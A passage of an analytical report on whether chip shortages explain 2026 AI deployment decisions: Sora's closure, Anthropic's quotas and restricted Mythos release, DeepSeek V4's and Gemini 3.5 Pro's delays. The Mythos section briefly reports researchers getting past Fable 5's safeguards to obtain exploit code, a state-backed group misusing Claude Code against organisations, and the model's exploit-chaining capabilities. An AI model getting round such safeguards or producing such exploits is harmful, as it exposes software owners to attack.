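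The best evidence that OpenAI moved the chips comes from the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* summarises the Journal's report that OpenAI switched Sora's computing resources to a new model, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* adds that OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models. Both accounts rely on the Journal's reporting, so they are not independent evidence, but Brockman's remarks are consistent with them. Spud was meant for coding and business products, and Brockman was still describing it as a forthcoming model after the announcement. For a while, therefore, chips that had run a public product were running an unreleased model.

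The number of chips can be estimated. The Journal put Sora's cost at about $1 million a day. Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, an investment research report, estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took 40 minutes of one GPU's time. Together these figures give:

$1,000,000 ÷ $1.30 ≈ 770,000 clips a day

770,000 clips × 40 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 21,000 GPUs

Sacra's own estimate of the total cost is much higher, at $15 million a day. That would mean users made more than 11 million clips a day, or 23 for each of the roughly 500,000 people who still used the app daily, although free users could make only about five. The Journal's figure implies one or two clips per person, which is more plausible. If the Journal's figure is right, closing the app freed about as many chips as OpenAI had expected to install in one week in February 2025, and cancelling the training runs would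 have freed more.

Sora was also easy to give up. Daily users had fallen by half from a peak of about a million, and monthly downloads dropped from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. On a public ranking of video models, the best version of Sora came 19th, behind models from Google, xAI and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kling. OpenAI had copyright problems, and some staff worried that large numbers of low-quality videos would hurt its reputation. Fortune's *AI plot twist* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would have dropped Sora so quickly if the company had seen a big future for it.

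Competition from Anthropic, whose Claude models were popular with programmers and businesses, made the choice more urgent. According to Inc.'s *OpenAI just killed Sora and it's all Anthropic's fault*, the Journal reported about a week before the announcement that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on coding and business customers. OpenAI's main coding product was Codex, an agent that writes software and can operate other programs. Brockman said that people who had never programmed were starting to use it, and that OpenAI employees had begun using it for other office work.

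Futurism's *Slopped Out* reports the Journal's conclusion that OpenAI closed Sora to free computing power, not because of its bills or copyright problems. The need for computing power is hard to separate from the bills, because the real cost of running Sora was what the same chips could have earned elsewhere. The shortage probably explains why OpenAI had to cut something, and weak demand explains why it cut Sora. Google and xAI kept offering video generation during the same shortage.

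The shortage held back OpenAI's own video service, since Sora closed and its planned successor was never trained. But it mostly shifted users to other companies, because people who wanted AI videos could move to rival services that ranked higher. By the autumn, AI video was in what The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* called "a quiet renaissance". Sora itself may return as a tool for professional film-makers. In October 2026, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), citing The Information, described talks between OpenAI and a start-up founded by the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would adapt Sora, and OpenAI would receive shares in the new company. The two sides had not agreed on whether OpenAI would hand over the model's parameters.

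Of the three episodes, the Sora closure is the most likely to have reduced a risky use. AP (2026) noted that Sora had caused alarm over deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. The closure removed a free and easy way to make them. The reduction was probably small, because half the app's users had already left, developers kept access to the model for another five months, and better video generators remained available elsewhere. The closure also did not undo earlier harm. A human rights group that collected coverage of the closure, including *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), also recorded campaigners' complaints about the lack of redress for people already affected.

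## Anthropic: usage limits for Claude and restricted access to Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic tightened the quotas on Claude, its public AI assistant, and gave a much stronger new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations. A shortage of computing power almost certainly explains the tighter quotas. The reason for restricting Mythos is less clear, because Anthropic considered the model dangerous and also found it very expensive to run. Safety was probably the main reason for keeping it from the public in April, but a lack of capacity affected which customers could use the version with safeguards that Anthropic released in June.

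### Tighter quotas on Claude

Claude subscribers have one usage allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. In late March Anthropic made the session allowance run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when it is morning or early afternoon in New York and afternoon in London. The weekly allowance stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, after days of complaints, an Anthropic employee explained the change on X and estimated that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Pro subscribers were affected most, while only about 2 per cent of those on the top plan would notice a difference.

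Anthropic had first tried rewarding off-peak use by doubling the session allowance outside the same six hours from 13 to 28 March (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). The busy period makes up only 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic's decision to move work away from the busiest hours is good evidence of a real shortage, because a company that only wanted more money from heavy users would have raised prices or cut the weekly allowance.

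Anthropic saved computing power in other ways too. It blocked third-party tools that could run around the clock on a flat-rate Claude subscription, and it lowered the default reasoning effort, which is how much the model works on a problem before it answers. *Release tension*, an article about the restrictions on Mythos, reports that Anthropic also began charging business customers based on how much they used.

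Quality also declined for reasons other than rationing. Users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company blamed its own mistakes. Users can rarely tell whether a poor answer comes from a fault or from an attempt to save computing power.

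These measures mostly redistributed access to Claude. People who could work at other hours or pay for a larger plan lost little. Pro subscribers who needed Claude during the American morning could use it less, so the shortage did slow deployment for them.

### From the leak to the public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a 24-hour review held beforehand to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It was Anthropic's first such review before an internal launch.

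The public learned about Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had left almost 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone on the internet. One was a draft announcement of a new class of model, larger and more capable than Opus, the company's best public line. Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, and that defenders would get it first so that they could strengthen their software. It also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

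On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a new security programme that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

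The one condition Anthropic named for releasing models like Mythos more widely was having safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. The April announcement did not repeat the draft's remark about making the model more efficient.

Later that spring Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account. Officials worried about the security risks of spreading a model that could exploit software flaws. They also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and feared that more users could limit the government's own access. Government agencies, including the National Security Agency, were already using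 Mythos. Anthropic's new supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add capacity.

Relations between the two sides were already difficult after talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified work broke down and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* describes the White House as moving back towards the company because its models were too powerful to ignore. In response to the report about the 70 companies, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding partners were continuing.

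On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. On 12 June the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

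| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 26 March | Draft announcement leaks | Staff and a few early customers |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | US government issues its order | No customers |
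| 26 June | Government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |
| 20 July | Fable 5 becomes a lasting part of the larger subscriptions | The public, with new quotas |

### The 19-day suspension

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was issued under the government's export-control powers and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

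A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI developers. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the same exploit.

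According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the public had been without it for 19 days. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government approved this on 26 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

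The order had nothing to do with a shortage of chips, and it did not apply to the weaker Claude models. If Anthropic's tests are right, those 19 days probably prevented little harm, because anyone could have used other models to find the same flaws.

### Safety or capacity?

Anthropic told critics that it had restricted Mythos purely for safety, according to Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. But in the model's system card, the company wrote that it had kept Mythos from the public "largely" because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which allows for a second reason.

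Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it has adopted for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos. This is consistent with the safety explanation. The dangers Anthropic assessed under the policy were chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself, and the automation of AI research, and it dealt with cyberattacks separately. A decision based on the risk of cyberattacks would therefore fall outside the policy.

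Evidence of danger also comes from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview completed every step of a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the whole attack. The institute expected the model to struggle against strong defences. Lee notes that other outside analysis suggested the advance was less fearsome than Anthropic had presented it.

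The leaked draft is the best evidence for the capacity explanation, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a shortage. The price also supports this explanation. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. *Release tension* infers that Mythos put a much heavier load on Anthropic's chips, and notes that a closed release let the company add customers only when it had the capacity to serve them. Anthropic had also tightened Claude's peak-hour quotas less than two weeks before it announced the restriction on Mythos.

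The Financial Times' sources also cited a lack of capacity, and OpenAI made similar claims to investors. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so its claims deserve less weight than the draft. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought both explanations were partly right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Mythos used a tiny share of the company's computing power. This was probably true, but it does not settle the question. Anthropic promised Glasswing and related users up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. Suppose they sent 25 input tokens for every output token, the ratio that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's employees. Then a million output tokens and the input that goes with them would cost:

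25 × $25 + $125 = $750

At that price, $100 million buys about 3.5 trillion tokens, ignoring any discount for stored input. At their rate of 60 trillion tokens a month, Meta's employees would have used that many in less than two days, although they were mostly using models that cost less to run.

The same calculation casts doubt on one of the White House's two objections. Going from 50 organisations to 120 would multiply use by 2.4, to a little over 8 trillion tokens, if the newcomers used as much on average as the first group. That is a small amount for a large AI provider, even if the organisations used them all within a few months. The partners may have used more than their credits, and a provider can run short of computing power at busy hours even when monthly use is modest. Still, Anthropic could plausibly say that computing power was not a constraint on adding 70 companies.

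Serving everyone is another matter. If price is a fair guide to computing cost, and users send the same number of tokens to either model, the extra load is easy to estimate:

extra load = share of Opus use that moves × (cost ratio − 1)

If a quarter of all Opus use had moved to Mythos Preview at five times the cost, the computing power needed for all the original Opus use would have doubled. Anthropic did not have enough computing power for its existing customers at peak hours, so it could hardly have offered Mythos to all its subscribers in April. Amodei's statement and the leaked draft can both be true, because one concerns 50 organisations and the other the public.

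This does not show that a shortage was the reason for the restriction. A company short of chips can still sell a model to anyone willing to pay a high price, and limit how much each customer uses. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, at a higher price per token than Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. Demand for Mythos would no doubt have been greater than for GPT-4.5, but Anthropic could have charged more. A shortage alone would have given it little reason to choose customers by the kind of software they maintain, or to let them use the model only for security.

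Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. *Release tension* points out that restricted access shifts power back to model developers and away from companies such as Cursor, which build products on other firms' models. A reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell is also useful to a company preparing a share offering. But Anthropic gave up revenue from Mythos for nine weeks, and its partners could check whether the reported flaws were real.

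### What the June release shows

By June Anthropic had both better safeguards and a cheaper model, so the release date fits either explanation.

Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic reported in its launch post that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

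The price had also fallen. Mythos 5 was at least roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for it, 60 per cent less than for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost the same as Mythos 5, which was still twice the price of Opus 4.8. By the formula above, moving a quarter of Opus use to Fable 5 would add 25 per cent to the load, compared with 100 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had planned in the leaked draft to make the model more efficient before a general release, and it seems to have done so. It may also have moved the model to more suitable chips or accepted a smaller profit. It was also adding capacity in 2026, partly by leasing data centres from SpaceX.

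Anthropic's preparations for the release suggest that it was waiting for safeguards rather than chips. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. It also accepted safeguards much broader than it wanted. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because Anthropic had not had time to separate them from the dangerous ones. Penn told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first. If Anthropic had still been waiting for chips, it would have had less reason to hurry the safeguards and more time to refine them.

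In June, anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners. A shortage of computing power cannot explain that difference. Anthropic's joint system card describes the two as configurations of one model, so they must need about the same computing power per token, and they have the same price. Anthropic, which was consulting the US government on access, was restricting the model's dangerous abilities.

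In October, Anthropic opened a programme that offered security professionals models with fewer safeguards. They had to apply for whichever of three access levels suited their work, and to qualify for it. If Anthropic had only been trying to save computing power, it would have sold access to the highest bidders instead of requiring applicants to qualify.

Anthropic's treatment of Fable 5 customers points to a shortage of computing capacity rather than a safety concern. Developers who paid by the token could use the model without a time limit from 9 June. Subscribers had the same model with the same safeguards, but Anthropic planned to include it in their subscriptions only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits. The company wrote that it would extend the period "if capacity allows" and restore the model to subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Safety cannot explain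 that difference, since a request from a subscriber is no more dangerous than the same request from a developer. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale just over a week earlier, so it had an interest in advertising high demand, but the plan is consistent with the quotas it had already imposed on Claude.

### Rationing Fable 5

The government's order interrupted the trial period after three days. For a week after Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they were supposed to pay for credits.

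Anthropic changed its mind later that month. From 20 July it included Fable 5 permanently in its Max and Team Premium plans, at half of their usage limits. A temporary bonus ended on the same day, which cut the limits themselves by a third. As The Decoder explains, subscribers could therefore spend half of an already smaller allowance on Fable 5:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the total allowance during the bonus period

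Pro and Team Standard subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token and no discount for stored input, $100 buys about 330,000 output tokens from Fable 5, a third of what the average Meta employee used in a day. Anthropic admitted that demand had been hard to manage and said it was still investing in capacity.

Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition forced the change. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and he asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. He believes the original plan came from worries about computing power, and wonders whether Anthropic will now have to cut back on training.

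If Willison is right, the limit was partly a choice, because Anthropic could find computing power for subscribers when it risked losing them to a competitor, even if it had to take some from research or other customers. Subscribers on the larger plans could still use Fable 5, but the shortage limited how much. Pro subscribers who could not afford API prices had to use Opus or another company's model.

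### The effect on misuse

The restriction on Mythos probably made cyberattacks harder for a while. For the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June, criminals could not simply open an account and use the model, and defenders had time to repair some of the flaws it had found. Quotas probably would not have achieved the same, since a determined attacker could have worked within a quota or paid for more. Slower sessions on weekday mornings would not have stopped a group like the one backed by the Chinese state that, according to Nolan's report on the leak, had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations before Anthropic noticed.

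The White House's refusal reduced the chance that someone would steal or misuse Mythos, but it may also have left some companies' software less well protected. If the 70 applicants were similar to the first members of Glasswing, they wanted the model to find flaws in their own software. To the extent that officials acted to preserve capacity for government use, they moved the benefit from those companies to government agencies.

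Neither the quotas nor the vetting applied to Anthropic's own work. Its staff had access to some version of the model for 15 weeks before the public did. Anthropic judged that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to cross the threshold in its safety policy, which is making two years of progress in one year, but it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

### What remains unknown

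It is unclear what Anthropic would have done in April if the safeguards had been ready but Mythos had still cost five times as much as Opus. Its treatment of Fable 5 suggests that it would have sold Mythos by the token and kept it out of most subscriptions. It is also unclear how long Anthropic would have waited if it had had plenty of chips but no new safeguards. The October rules for Mythos 5.1 suggest a long wait for the unrestricted version, but give little indication of how good the safeguards had to be before a public release.

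To separate the effects of the shortage and safety properly, outsiders would need to know what a Mythos token cost Anthropic to produce in April, how much capacity it could have taken from research, and when the classifiers first passed its tests. If they passed in early May, for example, the last month of waiting would look more like the result of a shortage, but if they passed in the first week of June, safety would explain almost all of the delay.

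## DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Pro: two late models and their causes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model months late, in April 2026. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and then dropped it. Both companies were short of computing power, and commentators linked both delays to chips. Chips were probably a major cause of DeepSeek's delay, mostly because the company was moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and less because it had too few. Google's main problem was that its model was not good enough at programming.

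### How late V4 was

DeepSeek became famous around the start of 2025, when its V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones on a very small reported budget. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) describes two versions: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller and cheaper V4-Flash. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models.

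The length of the delay depends on the starting date. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a newsletter article that translates Chinese reporting on the company, includes an account by the technology news site 36Kr of a serious training failure in mid-2025. That failure can explain at most the roughly ten months before the release, and DeepSeek would have needed part of that time anyway to finish and test the model. ChinaTalk puts the resulting delay at "months". Shortly before the launch, The Information still reported only that V4 would probably appear in the next few weeks.

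### What moving a model to other chips involves

A finished model consists of its parameters and a description of the calculations that use them. The parameters are numbers that a developer can copy to any machine. The calculations are harder to move because they are carried out by small programs called kernels, which engineers tune to the memory and processors of a particular chip. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, which Huawei's Ascend chips do not run. A developer who changes chips therefore has to rewrite the kernels, check that they give the right results, and tune them until they are fast enough to use.

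A Chinese technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk found several signs of this work in V4's technical report. One was that DeepSeek had written kernels in TileLang, a language for describing calculations in more general terms. A compiler translates the description for different chips, so engineers have less to rewrite for each one.

DeepSeek also adopted a number format called MXFP4 for inference and for the later stages of training. It stores each number in about four bits, half as many as FP8, the Nvidia-based format that DeepSeek had relied on. If DeepSeek stored all of V4-Pro's parameters this way, they would take up half the memory:

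1.6 trillion parameters × 8 bits = 1,600 gigabytes

1.6 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 800 gigabytes

Because memory bandwidth limits how fast chips generate answers, halving the data can speed up inference considerably. The full benefit requires a chip that can also calculate with four-bit numbers. Huawei's new Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do this, but the older Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had been using cannot.

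The third change concerns communication between chips. V4 divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that combines this exchange with the calculation so that processors wait less, and ran it successfully on Ascend chips.

Training is harder to move to new chips than inference. During inference, a provider can repeat a failed request, and a fault on one machine affects few users. During training, thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and each update to the parameters builds on the last. Small numerical errors can accumulate until the model stops improving. Engineers then have to work out whether the fault lies in the chips, the network between them, the new kernels or the model's design.

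This difference helps explain why DeepSeek apparently changed chips for inference but not for most of the training. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips, but ChinaTalk concludes that it still used Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's conclusion is more convincing because the blogger reached the same one from the technical report.

### Why V4 was late

36Kr attributed the delay to DeepSeek moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips and to a change in how the company made decisions. An insider told the site that DeepSeek was adapting to different chips when the training run failed, but did not say outright that the run had failed on Huawei's chips. Staff also disagreed about the direction of training, and the demands of the founder, Liang Wenfeng, were hard to reconcile with the work. ChinaTalk links the failure to Chinese chips more loosely, arguing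 that it probably resulted from the expectation that DeepSeek would prove their worth.

A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, CCTV, also attributed the delay to the move to Chinese chips. It said DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend chips instead of hurrying out new versions, according to The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The Chinese government wants the country to depend less on foreign chips, so a state outlet has good reason to present a delay as a deliberate strategy. But the changes in V4 are consistent with months of reworking.

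DeepSeek also lost important staff. The Shanghai news site The Paper, cited by ChinaTalk, listed departures to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, including people who had worked on language models and agents. These departures may have slowed V4, but V4's troubles may also have caused some of them. DeepSeek had not built a large business after its success in 2025, and by April 2026 it was seeking outside investment, partly to keep its researchers.

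US export controls bar Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the resulting shortage was one reason DeepSeek moved to Huawei chips. But the shortage cannot fully explain why DeepSeek was late, because Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas faced the same controls and all released strong open-weight models in 2026 before V4 appeared. According to ChinaTalk, other Chinese developers relied on Nvidia chips that were smuggled in or rented abroad, while DeepSeek took on more of the burden of making Chinese chips work. If DeepSeek had also relied on Nvidia chips, it would probably have finished V4 sooner.

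Those competitors also limited the effect on users. Developers waiting for a cheap, capable open-weight model already had several to choose from. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, cost $4 per million output tokens, only slightly more than the $3.48 DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro.

The shortage had a clearer effect on what V4 could do. V4 handles only text, though outsiders had expected it to also understand and generate images or other media. 36Kr attributes this mainly to a lack of computing power and cash, which led DeepSeek to postpone the training for media generation.

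### DeepSeek's promise of lower prices

DeepSeek wrote in a footnote to its launch announcement that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much V4-Pro traffic it could handle. It expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 "supernodes" (large clusters of linked chips) in volume in the second half of 2026.

V4-Pro was already cheap. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens, about nine times as much, and Anthropic charged $25, about seven times as much. Customers who could manage with a weaker model could use V4-Flash for $0.28, a twelfth of the price of V4-Pro.

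The footnote is good evidence that DeepSeek lacked chips to serve V4-Pro. It does little to show that the shortage determined the release date, because DeepSeek launched the model months before it expected the new chips in large numbers. The shortage of chips for serving the model reduced the scale of the deployment but did not delay it.

DeepSeek also had to compete for the Ascend chips with companies that wanted to sell access to V4. Before the launch, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PR chips, partly to offer the model through their cloud services, and that the orders had raised the chip's price by 20 per cent in a few weeks. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the chips in 2026, so these three companies alone wanted a large share of the year's supply.

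ChinaTalk equates those 750,000 chips with one week of American production, after adjusting for quality. This seems plausible. JPMorgan forecasts 16.3 million AI chips for 2026, or about 310,000 a week, so the comparison implies that one Ascend 950PR does roughly 40 per cent of the work of an average AI chip. Huawei's output could substantially help DeepSeek, a fairly small company, without ending the shortage in China.

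The autumn price war could have forced DeepSeek to lower its prices even if Huawei had delivered no new chips. A price cut then would therefore be weak evidence that the chips had arrived. It would be much stronger evidence if DeepSeek lifted the limits on V4-Pro traffic soon after a large delivery.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro: promised for June, then dropped

When Google launched the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, it wrote that its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) notes that many people had expected 3.5 Pro even earlier, at Google's developer conference in May.

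| Date in 2026 | What happened | Expected release of 3.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash | June |
| Late June | Business Insider reports a postponement | July |
| 16 July | Bloomberg reports that the model is months behind schedule | No date |
| 21 July | Google launches three cheaper models and says it has begun pre-training Gemini 4 | No date |
| 30 September | Google gives Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners | Cancelled |
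| 13 October | Google opens Gemini 4 Argon to the public | Cancelled |

Bloomberg's sources blamed the delay mainly on the model's weak programming ability. Google was trying to bring 3.5 Pro closer to competitors' models, but many parts of the company had a say in the release, and rival groups within it were building their own AI coding tools. 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, adds that Google updated the training data in late June to improve the model's programming, with disappointing results. Reuters' sources also said the model had missed its targets in internal tests, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌推出三款低成本Gemini模型 旗舰3.5 Pro延期未发* (2026). Google did not confirm this.

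Another explanation was that the model used too many tokens. 新浪网's *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026) relayed Business Insider's report that Google would use the extra weeks to collect feedback from testers and improve the model, and its headline named token consumption as the weakness. Reasoning models and agents can differ greatly in how many tokens they need for the same task. If one needs twice as many as its rival, and each token takes the same computing power, the provider can complete only half as many tasks with the same chips. This matters more during a shortage, but customers dislike high token use even without one because they wait longer and pay more. Google was also reducing token use in its cheaper models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, needed up to 17 per cent fewer output tokens than its predecessor. For tasks in which generating the output takes most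 of the computing power, the same chips could complete up to 20 per cent more of them.

Google eventually skipped 3.5 Pro in favour of the next generation, as a spokesperson confirmed when the company announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (The Express Tribune, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). By then Google had reorganised its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Its founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini project had left. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, also attributes the delay partly to poor morale at DeepMind.

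Google released Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The public therefore waited about three and a half months past the end of June for a new Google flagship. In the meantime, they could use Google's Flash models or its competitors' best models.

### How much of Google's delay chips can explain

Google was short of computing power. Around March, it told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Google Gemini AI capacity shortage delays Meta's AI projects* (2026). Meta had to limit its token use, and some internal projects fell behind. This is one of the clearest cases of a shortage slowing deployment, but it affected Meta's use of existing Gemini models and did not involve the release of 3.5 Pro.

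华尔街见闻 reports that Google's own engineers often hit capacity limits on the company's internal AI tools after it started pushing them to use AI. The limits came in a year when Google expected to invest $180–190 billion. They may have made 3.5 Pro worse at programming, since engineers who use a model less give its developers less feedback. If so, the shortage contributed indirectly to the delay, but 华尔街见闻 also blames many engineers' long-standing distrust of AI-written code and Google's fear that its private code would leak into training data.

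MarketScale's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slips behind schedule amid benchmark misses* makes the stronger claim that the delay is one symptom of a wider lack of infrastructure. Its evidence is the limit on Meta, but that limit does not show that Google lacked the chips to finish or release 3.5 Pro. MarketScale also dates the limit to July, although the Financial Times reported in June that Google had told Meta about it in the spring.

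The order of events counts against a shortage as the main cause. Google already knew that capacity was tight when it set the deadline, since it turned Meta down around March and promised two months later to release 3.5 Pro in June. Demand could have grown faster than Google expected after that. But the reports of what went wrong in June and July are about test results, and Google's emergency measure was to change the training data, which would have been an odd response to a lack of chips.

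Google could also have released a good model despite limited serving capacity, by charging a high price, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or by restricting subscribers' use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Instead it cancelled 3.5 Pro and released Argon, which is larger than its Pro models and so probably needs more computing power per token. New chips and more efficient software may have made Argon easier to serve by October, but a lack of serving capacity in July would have been a reason to postpone 3.5 Pro rather than cancel it.

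The shortage may still have influenced the decision to give up on 3.5 Pro. Google was pre-training Gemini 4 by 21 July, and any chips it used to repair 3.5 Pro were unavailable for Gemini 4. With more chips, it might have continued with both. But 3.5 Pro would very probably have missed its June release even if Google had had plenty of chips, because the model already had the programming problems.

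### Why a shortage at the time proves little

Nearly every large AI developer was short of chips at some point in 2026. Most models that were late that year were therefore late during a shortage, whatever had delayed them. A standard rule of probability shows how little the coincidence counts:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the shortage caused the delay ÷ chance of the evidence if something else did)

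If most developers were short of chips, learning that the developer of a late model was short is only weak evidence that the shortage caused the delay. Suppose 90 per cent of developers were short, and someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a shortage or something else delayed the model. The developer was certain to be short if a shortage caused the delay, and 90 per cent likely to be short if something else did. Learning that it was short therefore raises the probability that a shortage was to blame from 50 to only 53 per cent.

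More specific evidence can change the odds much more. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 more widely in the week it expected new chips, which suggests that a chip shortage had delayed the wider release. Google tried and failed to fix 3.5 Pro with new training data, which suggests that its delay had a different cause. Evidence from competitors also helps. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, for instance, released models on time under the same export controls.

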